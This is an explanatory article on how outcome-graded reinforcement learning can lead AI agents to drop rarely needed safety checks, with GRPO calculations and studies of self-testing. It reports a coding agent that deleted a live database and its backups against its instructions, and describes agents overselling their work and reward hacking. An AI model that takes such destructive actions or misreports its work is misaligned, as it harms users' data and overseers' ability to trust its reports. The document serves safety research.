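# Outcome-graded training and the loss of rarely needed safety checks

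## What outcome-graded training rewards, and which checks are at stake

Outcome-graded training is a form of reinforcement learning that scores only the final result of an AI model's attempt at a task. Developers use it to train agents, which are language models that carry out work by running commands, editing files and operating other software. Much of that work includes steps that guard against some failure but seldom change what happens. For example, a coding agent assigned to clean out a database can check that a backup exists before it deletes anything. If the backup exists in 99 of 100 tasks, the check changes nothing in those 99 but prevents a permanent loss in the other one. Yet if the score depends only on whether the database ends up clean, an agent that skips the check can earn full marks in all 100 tasks, since nobody in training ever needs the lost data back. The question is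 whether training on such scores teaches agents to drop checks of this kind.

Something close to this happened in 2026 to PocketOS, a software company. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. In response, it deleted a storage volume that held the live database and its backups, although its instructions forbade destructive commands that nobody had explicitly requested. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives the account of Railway, the cloud platform that hosted the data. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine with rights over the whole account. Railway's programming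 interface carried out the deletion immediately, whereas its dashboard for human users would have allowed 48 hours to undo it. The backups had only appeared unavailable, and Railway recovered the data. Neither account explains why the agent failed to establish what it was about to delete. One incident is not enough to determine whether training wore away the habit of checking, training never instilled it, or the agent usually checks and misread this case.

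### From task to update

Outcome-graded training runs in a loop. A developer gives the model a task, and the model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts. A program grades the result of each rollout, and a training algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly, making whatever the model did in the high-scoring rollouts more likely and whatever it did in the low-scoring ones less likely. When an automatic check supplies the grade, this is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The check compares the final answer with a known solution in mathematics and runs tests in code.

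Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) describe such a setup in *CodeMidas*. They took open-source codebases, removed a working piece of functionality from each, and had Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5 rewrite it from a description of the required behaviour. They used 5,545 of these tasks, with 32 rollouts for each. A program adds the tests to the agent's environment only at grading. The reward is 1 if the work passes and 0 if it fails. A rollout can include up to 500 turns of reading, editing and running commands, and this reward is the only feedback the training algorithm receives on them.

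How accurate the digit is depends on the tests. A test suite covers only a fraction of the possible inputs, as *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out, so a program can pass it and still be wrong on the others. The Qwen Team argues more generally in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that every automatic check is a stand-in for what people want, and that training widens the gap between the two. Ye and colleagues tried to narrow that gap by having a reviewing agent look for wrong solutions that passed and right ones that failed, and by rejecting tasks with defective tests. But even a perfect test suite would grade only the program, not the conduct of the agent that wrote it.

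The algorithm in *CodeMidas* is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the workhorse of the field. GRPO compares each rollout only with the other rollouts of the same task. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage, the number that sets how strongly the update reinforces or discourages it:

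advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*COPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of the method, explains that rollouts scoring above the group average become more likely and those scoring below it less likely. Because the method relies on comparing rollouts within a group, developers often run GRPO with far more samples per task than they use with older methods, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reference book. Some developers, including Ye and colleagues, leave out the division by the standard deviation.

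Suppose six rollouts in a group of eight pass the database task. Two of the eight confirm the backup first, and one of those fails because of an unrelated typo in a query. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Rollout | Confirms backup | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| 2 | yes | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |
| 3 to 7 | no | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
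| 8 | no | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

*DeepSeekMath* describes an outcome-graded version of GRPO that gives every token in a rollout (every word fragment the model wrote) the same advantage. The command that confirmed the backup in rollout 1 therefore gets +0.58, the same as the deletion that followed it. The same command in rollout 2 gets −1.73 because of the typing error. The check has no score of its own, and training on this group makes it less likely overall, by chance. Over many groups such accidents roughly cancel, leaving the check's average effect on the result.

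If all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. When all eight pass, this is true even if four of the agents confirmed the backup and four deleted without looking. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) states more generally that equal scores within a group drive its contribution toward zero, however many of the rollouts were wrong. In *RLVP*, a study of how to train agents to respect rules, Li and Shi (2026) observe that outcome grading therefore provides little training signal early on, when nearly every attempt at a hard task fails, and again late in training, when nearly every attempt succeeds. GRPO also commonly includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This penalty should help preserve habits that don't affect the reward, but only as strongly as the developer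 weights it.

### What a check does to the grade

Outcome-graded training distinguishes rollouts only by their grades, so its effect on a check should depend mainly on how the check changes the grade.

Some checks raise the reward, because an agent that runs its own tests before handing in its work finds mistakes that the hidden tests would have found. Ye and colleagues compared rollouts of the same task at the same stage of training and found that rollouts passed 4.2 percentage points more often when the agent wrote and ran its own checks. During training, the average number of different verification commands after the last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53. The 4.2-point difference is a correlation, and an agent may also test more when it is already doing well, but the rise in verification commands is what one would expect if testing increases the reward.

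Confirming an authorization usually doesn't change the grade. For example, an agent checks whether its user may delete some records, finds that the user may, and proceeds. Li and Shi call a rule "outcome-neutral" if following or breaking it does not determine whether the agent solves the task. Their examples come from agents that make phone calls for people, and include calling only in business hours, completing the bank's authentication steps, and not repeatedly calling someone who does not answer. They also note that breaking such rules often increases apparent success because shortcuts save time, which doesn't quite fit the word "neutral". Probably few checks are neutral in every case. A check that finds nothing wrong adds a turn or two and otherwise changes nothing. But when the user lacks permission, an agent that checks and stops leaves the task undone and scores 0, while an agent that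 never checked scores 1.

Reporting that a task cannot be done properly lowers the grade more directly. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, describe a typical reward for mathematics problems. On a problem that has an answer, a correct answer earns 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, so a model can earn reward by guessing but not by admitting ignorance. Similarly, a coding agent that notices a contradiction in its specification, reports it, and leaves the function unwritten fails the hidden tests, whereas an agent that writes something plausible may pass. The extreme case is reward hacking, in which an agent earns the reward without doing the intended task.

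The same check can move from one of these groups to another when the grader changes. Testing how a program handles negative numbers raises the grade only if the hidden test suite includes negative numbers, however much the program's eventual users depend on that check. Likewise, if a developer makes the hidden tests look for a surviving copy of the data, confirming the backup raises the grade.

### Removed, never learned, or only reported

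The complaint that outcome grading makes agents careless can mean that training removes a check the model used to make, that training never teaches the check, or that the model reports a check it did not make. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and people often confuse them.

Showing that training removed a check requires counting how often the model made it before and after training, on the same tasks. Shi and colleagues did this for admissions of ignorance. They trained four open models on competition mathematics and tested them, before and after, on questions that have no answer. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30 percent of the time before training and 8 percent afterwards, and the other models also declined less often. The ordinary training problems all had answers, so the tendency to answer carried over to problems where declining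 was correct. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward, the same model declined 85 percent of the time after training. The loss evidently came from which behaviour the training problems rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself. The effect is also not limited to GRPO, since the team used PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the advantage with a separate network. The measure is strict, because only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box counted, so a model that expressed doubt in its reasoning and then guessed was recorded as having answered.

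*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) shows how easy it is to misjudge outcome grading without the earlier count. Before any reinforcement learning, a coding agent scored 26.8 for verification precision, a measure of its own verification. After GRPO on correctness alone, it scored 28.5, so by this measure the training removed nothing and added very little. With a fuller objective that also rewarded verification, it scored 41.7. Comparing only the last two scores would make outcome grading look harmful.

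Showing that training never teaches a check also requires the earlier count, to establish that the check was absent from the start. It helps to show as well that the model could have learned the check some other way. Li and Shi provide both kinds of evidence in a task they built for the purpose. The agent must change a protected file, but the change takes effect only if the agent has first read a separate access file and requested permission. If it skips either step, the system reports success but leaves the protected file unchanged. The untrained model never read the access file, even with the rule in its prompt, and no method that relied on reward alone changed this. Adding a single demonstration of the correct procedure to training raised success on new instances to 100 percent. The check would have raised the grade from 0 to 1, but reward alone failed to teach it because an update can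 reinforce only behavior that occurs in some rollout, and the model never read the access file during training on reward alone.

In the same paper's main comparison, agents given outcome-only training on system-administration and customer-service tasks solved the tasks but broke outcome-neutral rules in nearly every episode. Li and Shi report no violation rate from before training for that comparison. The result shows that outcome grading did not produce compliance, but it is equally consistent with training having destroyed a habit of following the rules and with the agents never having had one.

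Checking for a false report means comparing what the agent wrote about its work with the record of its commands. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of coding sessions, does this for what it calls overselling, where an agent suggests that its work is more complete or better verified than the transcript supports. The paper describes the cases it found as rare but non-negligible, given how much production code agents now write. It cautions against ranking models by these cases, because each model had a different and non-random set of sessions.

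A report that fails such a comparison may still be an honest mistake. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examined ten statements in which agents in a live system said they had fixed something in the code, and searched the code mechanically for each fix. Four of the statements failed this check. In two of those four, the agent had named the wrong place for the fix, which makes the report faulty but is poor evidence that the agent invented a check. Ten statements from one system are also too few to estimate how often false reports occur. To attribute false reports to outcome grading, one would again need to know how often the same model made them before training.

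For the other two claims, checks have to be counted from the log of commands, because the agent may report checks it didn't run. If training removed a check but the agent kept reporting it, a study based on the agent's summaries would show no change.

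## What a rarely useful check is worth to the learning algorithm

An agent that looks for a backup before every deletion pays a small price each time and gains something only when the backup is missing. Let q be the share of training tasks in which the check saves the graded result, Δ the reward at stake in those tasks, and c the reward that checking costs in every task. An agent that always checks then earns qΔ − c more per task, on average, than one that never does. Training that raises the average reward therefore favours the check only if

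q × Δ > c

With a pass-or-fail grade, Δ is 1. A check that saves one result in a hundred is then worth making if it subtracts 0.005 from the reward on each task, but not if it subtracts 0.02.

A check lowers the reward directly when developers subtract a little for every extra word or command to keep agents quick. Without such a penalty, a check can still lower the reward by using up the agent's last turns before it finishes the task. If that happens in one task out of 200, c is 0.005.

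Only failures that lower the grade count towards q. If nobody in training needs the lost data, q is zero however much harm the same deletion would do in real use, and any drawback makes the check a net loss. A failure that the grader detects counts for no more than one failed task. Suppose a deletion goes wrong once in 1,000 tasks and destroys as much value as 10,000 successful tasks create. An agent that never checks then loses its user an average of ten tasks' worth of value per task, while its average grade falls by only 0.001.

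Agents can also check selectively, which makes each check worth more. Suppose the backup is missing in 1 percent of tasks, all of them among the 5 percent where the storage volume has an unfamiliar name. Then q is 20 percent for tasks with unfamiliar names and zero for the rest, so an agent that notices the names can justify a check that takes much more effort there. Outcome-graded training could therefore in principle teach an agent to check where the risk is higher, provided that the failure lowers the grade and the agent can see some sign of the risk.

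### How GRPO weighs the check

In GRPO, a check affects the update only through differences in reward within a group. Li and Shi write the reward as R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome, Φ scores something the agent did along the way, and β is the weight of that score. The variance of the reward within a group is then

Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O,Φ)

Var(O) measures how much the rollouts differ in their results, and Var(Φ) measures how much they differ in conduct. The covariance is positive if rollouts with better conduct also tend to get better results. When all rollouts succeed or all fail, O is the same for each, so Var(O) and the covariance are zero and only β²Var(Φ) is left. Under pure outcome grading, β is also zero, so the algorithm learns nothing about the check from such a group.

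Groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability of such a group as p^G + (1−p)^G, where G is the number of rollouts and p is the chance that a single rollout succeeds. At p = 0.99 and G = 8, that is 92 percent. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, they put the share at 44 percent for groups of eight. They also prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the length of GRPO's update on a task is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which peaks when half the rollouts succeed. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses adding artificial failures to an all-correct group. This creates nonzero advantages, but every correct rollout gets the same one, whether or not it checked.

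Li and Shi use the decomposition to argue for adding a penalty on bad moves, but it applies equally well to a penalty c on checking. If Φ is 1 for a rollout that checks and 0 for one that doesn't, then β = −c, and when every rollout in a group succeeds, this penalty is the only part of the reward that varies. Its effect then depends on whether the developer divides by the standard deviation.

In an illustrative example, each group has eight rollouts, and four of them check for a backup. The backup is missing in 1 percent of tasks. In those tasks, an agent that checks makes a new backup and passes, while an agent that doesn't check fails. Every rollout passes in the other 99 percent. Checking reduces the reward by 0.005.

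| | Backup exists (99% of tasks) | Backup missing (1% of tasks) | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if the agent checks | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Reward if it does not | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Standard deviation in the group | 0.0025 | 0.4975 | – |
| Centred advantage of checking (reward minus mean) | −0.0025 | +0.4975 | +0.0025 |
| Normalized advantage of checking (divided by standard deviation) | −1 | +1 | −0.98 |

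With centred advantages, training favours the check, as the break-even condition predicts, because 0.01 is greater than 0.005. Dividing by the standard deviation reverses this, because it turns a loss of 0.005 into an advantage of −1, as large as the advantage of +1 that the check gets for saving a whole task. The average normalized advantage is 2q − 1, so under these assumptions training favours the check only if it saves the result in more than half of all tasks. The size of the loss does not affect this average, so a loss of 0.0005 would discourage the check as much as one of 0.005.

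Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derived the same cancellation for length penalties. In a group of correct answers that differ only in penalized length, the size of the penalty appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so it cancels. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a more general version. If seven of eight rollouts earn equal rewards and one earns slightly more, that one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same values as if it alone had succeeded.

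Some experimental evidence suggests that normalization changes where training settles. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculated that, with a bonus for diverse answers, dividing by the standard deviation would move that point by up to 0.19. Two trained 9-billion-parameter models settled within 0.01 of the calculated values. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment with a rarely useful check.

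The reversal occurs only if every rollout that checks receives a small deduction from its reward. If checking instead makes one rollout in 200 fail outright, the average reward falls by the same amount, but in most groups every rollout gets the same reward, so those groups have no effect on training, and normalized training still slightly favours the check. A pass-or-fail reward with no deductions therefore avoids this problem. For the cancellation to hold, the deduction must also be large compared with the small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

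Unrelated failures weaken the effect. One such failure in a group of eight raises the standard deviation to about 0.33, so the deduction separates the rollouts that check from those that don't by only about 0.015, instead of 2. But a few all-success groups are enough to outweigh a rare benefit. If each rollout in the illustration has a 40 percent chance of failing for some unrelated reason, all eight still pass in 1.7 percent of the ordinary groups. Those groups alone push against the check about two and a half times as hard as the missing-backup groups push for it.

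Large length deductions can also penalize careful work in groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. *DRPO* (2025) gives the example of six answers, three of them correct, whose rewards after a length penalty are 0.73, 0.6, 0.2 and three zeros. The penalty lowers the longest correct answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17, so training discourages that answer even though it is correct. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that this may be unavoidable for longer-than-average answers when, say, 15 of 16 rollouts are correct.

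Small differences in reward can also be noise, and division magnifies noise as much as it magnifies real differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of agent training, proves a lower bound on the noise in the update and shows that this bound rises as the variance of a task's rewards falls. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved results when rewards were noisy and close together, and made little difference when they were sparse and exact.

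Developers can avoid the reversal in several ways. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the method, leaves out the division. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* considers dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the proportions between groups. A method called DAPO discards groups in which every rollout is correct or every rollout is wrong. In the illustration, this removes the 99 percent of groups that punish the check and keeps the 1 percent that reward it. If a tenth of rollouts fail for unrelated reasons, the surviving groups still favour the check by a little over two to one. The filter must be based on correctness alone, because a filter based on total reward would keep groups whose rollouts differ only in the deduction.

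Chang and colleagues chose DAPO partly for this reason, but their results suggest that the cancellation is only partial in practice. The size of the length penalty still mattered when they trained a small model with ordinary GRPO. The weaker of two penalties gave 4.0 percent higher accuracy and a 4.4 percent smaller reduction in length.

All these calculations average over many tasks, but a single update uses only a few. If a check matters in 0.1 percent of tasks, a batch of 64 has about a 6 percent chance of containing a task where it matters. The 5,545 coding tasks of Ye and colleagues would include five or six. At least one rollout in that task's group must also perform the check. If the model checks only once in 100 attempts, a group of eight includes a check about 8 percent of the time, so roughly one update in 200 contains any evidence in the check's favour. Ecoffet and André (2021),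 in *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, found a similar difficulty in simulated agents that had to pick a partner when most candidates would never cooperate. As worthwhile partners became rarer, methods that follow the gradient of the reward, as GRPO does, had trouble finding a good policy, while an evolutionary search was unaffected.

### Removal, drift and spillover

Active removal happens when a check costs reward and its benefits don't make up for it. The push then has the same direction on average in update after update, so it accumulates. A penalty for drifting from the starting model resists, but a small difference in reward can overwhelm it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a limit for one form of this penalty. The probability left for all strategies other than the best one is at most

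penalty weight × (1 − starting probability of the best strategy) / reward gap

If an agent originally checked half the time, the gap in favour of skipping is 0.005, and the penalty weight is 0.0001, then by this formula the agent ends up checking at most 1 percent of the time. A penalty weight of 0.001 would allow up to 10 percent.

A check can become rarer during training even if it makes no difference to the reward. The average update then leaves its probability unchanged, but individual updates still raise or lower it by accident, as the typing error did in the earlier example. These accidents cancel only on average over many training runs. In any one run the check may become rarer, and then fewer rollouts contain it. Once none do, no grade can reinforce it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward itself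 pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that a penalty for moving away from the starting model only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The argument is about final outcomes. It plausibly applies to intermediate steps too, but this is unproven.

Repeating the training with different random seeds should help distinguish drift from removal. Under drift, some runs would lose the check while others would keep it or perform it more often, whereas removal should make it less frequent in nearly all runs.

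Spillover is the effect that training on other tasks has on a check. An agent uses the same parameters on every task, and GRPO gives every token in a high-reward rollout the same credit. If quick rollouts earn more reward on thousands of tasks, training may reinforce haste in general, including on tasks where a check would not lower the reward or would even raise it. Chang and colleagues criticise ordinary length penalties for a related reason, which is that they penalise necessary reasoning as well as redundant re-checking. The clearest measured case of spillover is probably the loss of "I don't know" answers that Shi and colleagues found. Spillover can also help, since an agent that earns reward by testing its code may become more careful on other tasks. Researchers could isolate spillover by training an agent on tasks that offer no opportunity for the check, then counting how often it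 makes the check on tasks that do.

An agent can lose these checks in training without wanting to cut corners. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, makes the same point about neglected aspects of quality in general. It also warns against counting such neglect together with active cheating, such as tampering with tests, in a single rate of reward hacking.

### The multitask problem in economics

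Economists have studied a similar problem in the design of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. A production worker, for instance, has to make goods and look after the machine. Paying per piece encourages the worker to make more goods but draws attention away from the machine.

In their simplest version the worker chooses how much effort to put into two duties. The employer sees a noisy measure of the first only, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of that measure. If both duties receive some effort, the best bonus is proportional to

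B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each duty is worth to the employer. C₁₂ measures how much effort on one duty raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ measures how much effort on the second duty raises the cost of further effort on that same duty. When the duties compete for the worker's attention, C₁₂ is positive, and the best bonus falls as the unmeasured duty becomes more valuable, because the employer cannot reward that duty and can encourage it only by paying less for the measured one.

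The bonus can even fall to zero. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, nobody can measure a home contractor's attention to detail, but the job is worthless without it. The best contract in their model is then a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This result assumes that people do some work willingly without a bonus. The nearest counterpart to that willingness in an AI agent would be the habits it has before outcome-graded training begins. By analogy, a developer could protect those habits by training less hard on outcomes, but would give up some of the skill that such training brings.

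Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe workers who act differently in different states of the world. The probability of a state then multiplies both the benefit and the effort of acting in it, so the probability cancels out. Putting out a fire is worth the effort however seldom fires break out. Checks are different because the agent has to make them before it knows which state it is in. It gives up c every time and gains Δ only in a share q of tasks, so rarity makes a check less worthwhile but not the response to what the check finds.

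Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. They describe the quality of an agent's work along N dimensions, of which the grader covers K. The developer gives dimension i a weight w, the grader gives it a weight r, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, says how far the agent's behaviour follows the grader instead of the developer's own aims. The agent then acts as if the weights were:

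- λr + (1 − λ)w for a dimension that the grader covers
- (1 − λ)w for a dimension that it does not cover

The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions, with diminishing returns on each. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the developer would want, and that it puts in strictly less whenever both amounts are positive. If the first bit of effort on a dimension brings only a limited return, the agent may put no effort into it.

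They also define a distortion index, the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the developer's. For every uncovered dimension it equals 1 − λ, the lowest possible value. The index is barely higher for a rare catastrophe that the grader records as one ordinary failed task. If λ is 0.5 and the grader gives the failure a hundredth of its true weight, the index is 0.505, compared with 0.5 for a failure that the grader misses completely. Including a rare failure in the grade is therefore not enough to make the agent weight it in proportion to the harm.

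Wang and Huang also prove a theorem that the problem grows with the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. If a fixed fraction of pairs create new ways for work to go wrong, and the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of quality that the grader covers falls towards zero. Wang and Huang predict that the same model will neglect ungraded quality more when it has more tools, but they leave testing this to future work.

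Wang and Huang call the distortion inevitable, which is too strong a claim for agents as developers actually train them. Their proof relies on a fixed budget, so more effort on graded work leaves less for ungraded work. An agent that needs 60 turns and may take 500 has little need to make that tradeoff. If the extra turns don't reduce its reward, c is close to zero and drift is the greater risk. Wang and Huang also acknowledge that effort on graded work can improve the quality of related ungraded work.

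Their answer to the objection that a single evaluator could judge the whole attempt is also weak. They reply that a single score controls only one dimension out of N, but a score equal to the developer's own weighted sum of all N dimensions would cause no distortion. Real graders cause distortion because they leave out or underweight some of those dimensions.

### When outcome feedback is enough

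Even when a check's value does reach the grade, the learning algorithm has to work out which of many steps deserves the credit. One might expect this to need far more data than scoring every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that it often doesn't, at least for learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Their method fits a reward for each step so that the step rewards add up to the recorded totals, and then uses the fitted rewards in place of the missing ones. Leaving out a logarithmic term, the error in estimating how well a policy would score is at most of the order of

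H^1.5 × √(C / n)

H is the number of steps in an attempt, and n is the number of recorded attempts. C is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some situation and how often the recorded agents did. Suppose a policy always checks before deleting, and the recorded agents reached the same point equally often but checked once in 1,000 times. Then C is at least 1,000, and the same guarantee needs 1,000 times as many recorded attempts as it would if the agents had always checked.

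*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that gather their own experience, as agents do in RLVR. It gives an algorithm that comes within ε of the best possible reward after a number of attempts proportional to 1/ε², multiplied by terms for task length, the variety of situations and the complexity of the models the algorithm fits. Theorists consider this efficient. But a check that saves 0.1 percent of results adds at most 0.001 to the average reward, so an otherwise optimal policy without the check already satisfies the guarantee at ε = 0.1. Tightening ε to 0.001 multiplies the number of attempts needed for the guarantee by 10,000. These figures are upper limits, and an algorithm may need fewer attempts in practice. They also apply to an algorithm that deliberately explores, which standard GRPO does not do in the same way.

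Chen and colleagues constructed a family of two-step tasks in which outcome feedback is far worse than feedback on each step. The reward in these tasks depends on d unknown quantities. If an algorithm sees the reward for each step, the number of attempts it needs grows roughly with d². If it sees only the total reward, the number grows exponentially with d, whatever the algorithm. They also show that a simpler method, which first fits a reward model and then explores according to it, can get stuck indefinitely where it learns nothing new from its attempts, which is similar to the position of an agent that never tries a check.

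Both papers define the outcome as the sum of the rewards for the steps. If nobody in training needs the backup, checking that it exists adds nothing to that sum, so a policy that skips the check can be optimal by this definition. More attempts would only produce more evidence in favor of skipping it.

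## Checks that raise the grade: self-testing in coding agents and the effect of length penalties

Outcome grading gives an agent more reason to test its own code than to make almost any other check. Two training runs from 2026 suggest that self-testing does not decline under such training, whereas it should decline if the training made agents careless in general. One of the runs provides much better evidence than the other.

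### Self-testing in two coding agents

As Ye and colleagues trained MiMo-V2.5 on the *CodeMidas* tasks, the model began to run a wider range of verification commands after its last edit, including the project's own tests, short inline checks, temporary test programs and trial runs of the software. None of these commands led to another edit, so most of them presumably found nothing wrong. Training therefore increased a kind of check that usually looks redundant in hindsight.

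The increase also appeared on three outside benchmarks, but its size varied.

| Tasks | Different verification commands after the last edit | Turns per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing reported issues) | 0.80 → 0.96 | 37.3 → 50.1 |
| ProgramBench (building whole programs) | 0.93 → 0.99 | 155.1 → 122.8 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line work) | 2.01 → 2.61 | 59.2 → 69.5 |

The rise was about 30 percent on Terminal-Bench and 6 percent on ProgramBench. The ProgramBench figure may be noise, because the attempts with usable measurements could differ between checkpoints.

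It is less certain whether the extra testing caused any of the extra passes. The 4.2-point advantage of rollouts with self-written checks has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.8 to 6.6. The comparison is within tasks, so differences in task difficulty cannot explain the advantage, but it is still a correlation. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that a self-written test with a wrong expected result can also misdirect a repair. An experiment that forbade self-written tests in randomly chosen rollouts would show more clearly whether they cause more passes.

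Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) describe the other run in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks with hidden checks, and its scores rose by 4.7 to 20.0 points on all six outside benchmarks. They then compared the original and trained models' attempts at the same tasks. One task required a feature to work for both anonymous and named functions. The original model's code and tests all covered only the anonymous form, so it missed the fault that the hidden tests found. The trained model began with the named example in the specification and then tried several other variants. Another task was to write a decompressor, with no reference program to compare it with. The trained model first wrote a compressor, which let it generate its own test data.

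These cases show better testing, but they don't show how common it was. All three researchers work at Surge AI, the company whose experts built the training tasks, and they read the attempts themselves. They concentrated on tasks that the original model had failed and the trained model had passed, which is where the trained model is most likely to look careful. They report that both models tested often but differed in what they tested. The median number of steps fell after training, from 150 to 98 on one benchmark and from 102 to 78 on another, so the trained model may have run fewer tests in total.

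### Why testing paid

Both results fit the break-even condition, under which a check is worth making if it saves more reward than it loses. MiMo-V2.5 passed 35.0 percent of a held-out set of *CodeMidas* tasks before training and 44.7 percent afterwards, so more than half of all attempts failed the hidden tests, leaving many mistakes for self-testing to catch. If testing caused the whole 4.2-point difference, it raised the average reward per task by 0.042 out of 1, about four times as much as the backup check in the earlier illustration. Testing probably lost almost no reward, because there was no deduction for length and the agent could take up to 500 turns.

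Task selection also helped. Before training, Ye and colleagues had a frontier model attempt each task several times and kept only the tasks it sometimes passed and sometimes failed, partly because a task that everyone passes may have weak tests. The filter also gives GRPO more groups in which rewards differ, and so more chances to reinforce testing.

Such a filter can help or hurt the learning of a rarely needed check. Suppose one task in 100 has a missing backup that the grader detects. If the screening model checks for the backup in some attempts but not others, its results on that task are mixed, so the filter keeps the task while dropping many ordinary ones. The hazard then becomes more common in the training set. If the hazard instead occurs at random in 1 percent of attempts at any task, four screening attempts would all pass 96 percent of the time, and the filter would then remove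 the task.

Mehta and colleagues also designed a reward that makes one kind of check unusually valuable. Some of the tests for a task cover the behaviour that the user requested, and others cover behaviour that already worked. The reward is

(share of requested-behaviour tests passed) × (1 if every existing-behaviour test passes, otherwise 0)

An agent that passes 3 of 12 requested tests and breaks nothing earns 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks an existing feature earns 0. In one of the paper's examples, the original model overlooked a requirement and failed 16 of 137 requested tests, which under this reward would lower its score by about 0.12. Breaking an existing feature would have removed the remaining 0.88. A check for such breakage can therefore be worth running even if it finds a fault only a seventh as often as a check for missed requirements. Breakage carries the larger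 penalty because the developer chose this reward, and the penalty applies only to failures the developer thought to test for.

Checking can also increase under outcome grading in mathematics, where the model rereads or recomputes instead of running tests. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that verification and backtracking rose from almost nothing to about 50 percent during training in the model Mistral-Small-24B. Mistral-7B-v0.1 showed no noticeable increase, so the reward alone was not enough to produce these behaviours.

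A model that checks its work more often does not necessarily check it better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small models on mathematics with a reward for correct answers only, then asked them to judge solutions written by another model. Their accuracy as judges did not improve consistently, changing by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for judging their own solutions correctly, accuracy rose by 5.0 to 16.7 points. The largest of these models then solved problems about as well as its answer-trained counterpart (38.4 against 38.9 percent) with roughly a quarter of the tokens. The researchers think it had learned to recognize when a check was needed, but the token count alone does not establish this.

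### What rechecking costs and what it catches

Developers have good reason to want fewer checks, because most checks change nothing. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label the steps in mathematical reasoning by several models. They separated rechecks, which verify an earlier result, from changes of strategy. Between 85 and 95 percent of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

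*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found much the same for models' reflections after they first reach an answer. Across eight models and five sets of mathematics problems, over 90 percent of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and mostly under 2 percent corrected a wrong answer. Reflections that left the answer unchanged count as "confirmatory" even when the model re-examined a wrong answer and kept it, so the category includes cases where a check was needed but the model's check was not good enough.

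Reflection after the first answer rarely corrected it, but still raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. This reflection used 16.8 to 47.8 percent of all tokens. Models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, so they were not saving it for problems where an error was likely.

Long and colleagues tried to remove the unnecessary rechecks without further training. A small classifier detects when the model is about to recheck something. The system then finds the 30 most similar rechecks in a collection of 10,000 past ones. If more than 80 percent of those were unnecessary, it inserts a sentence telling the model that the result needs no further checking.

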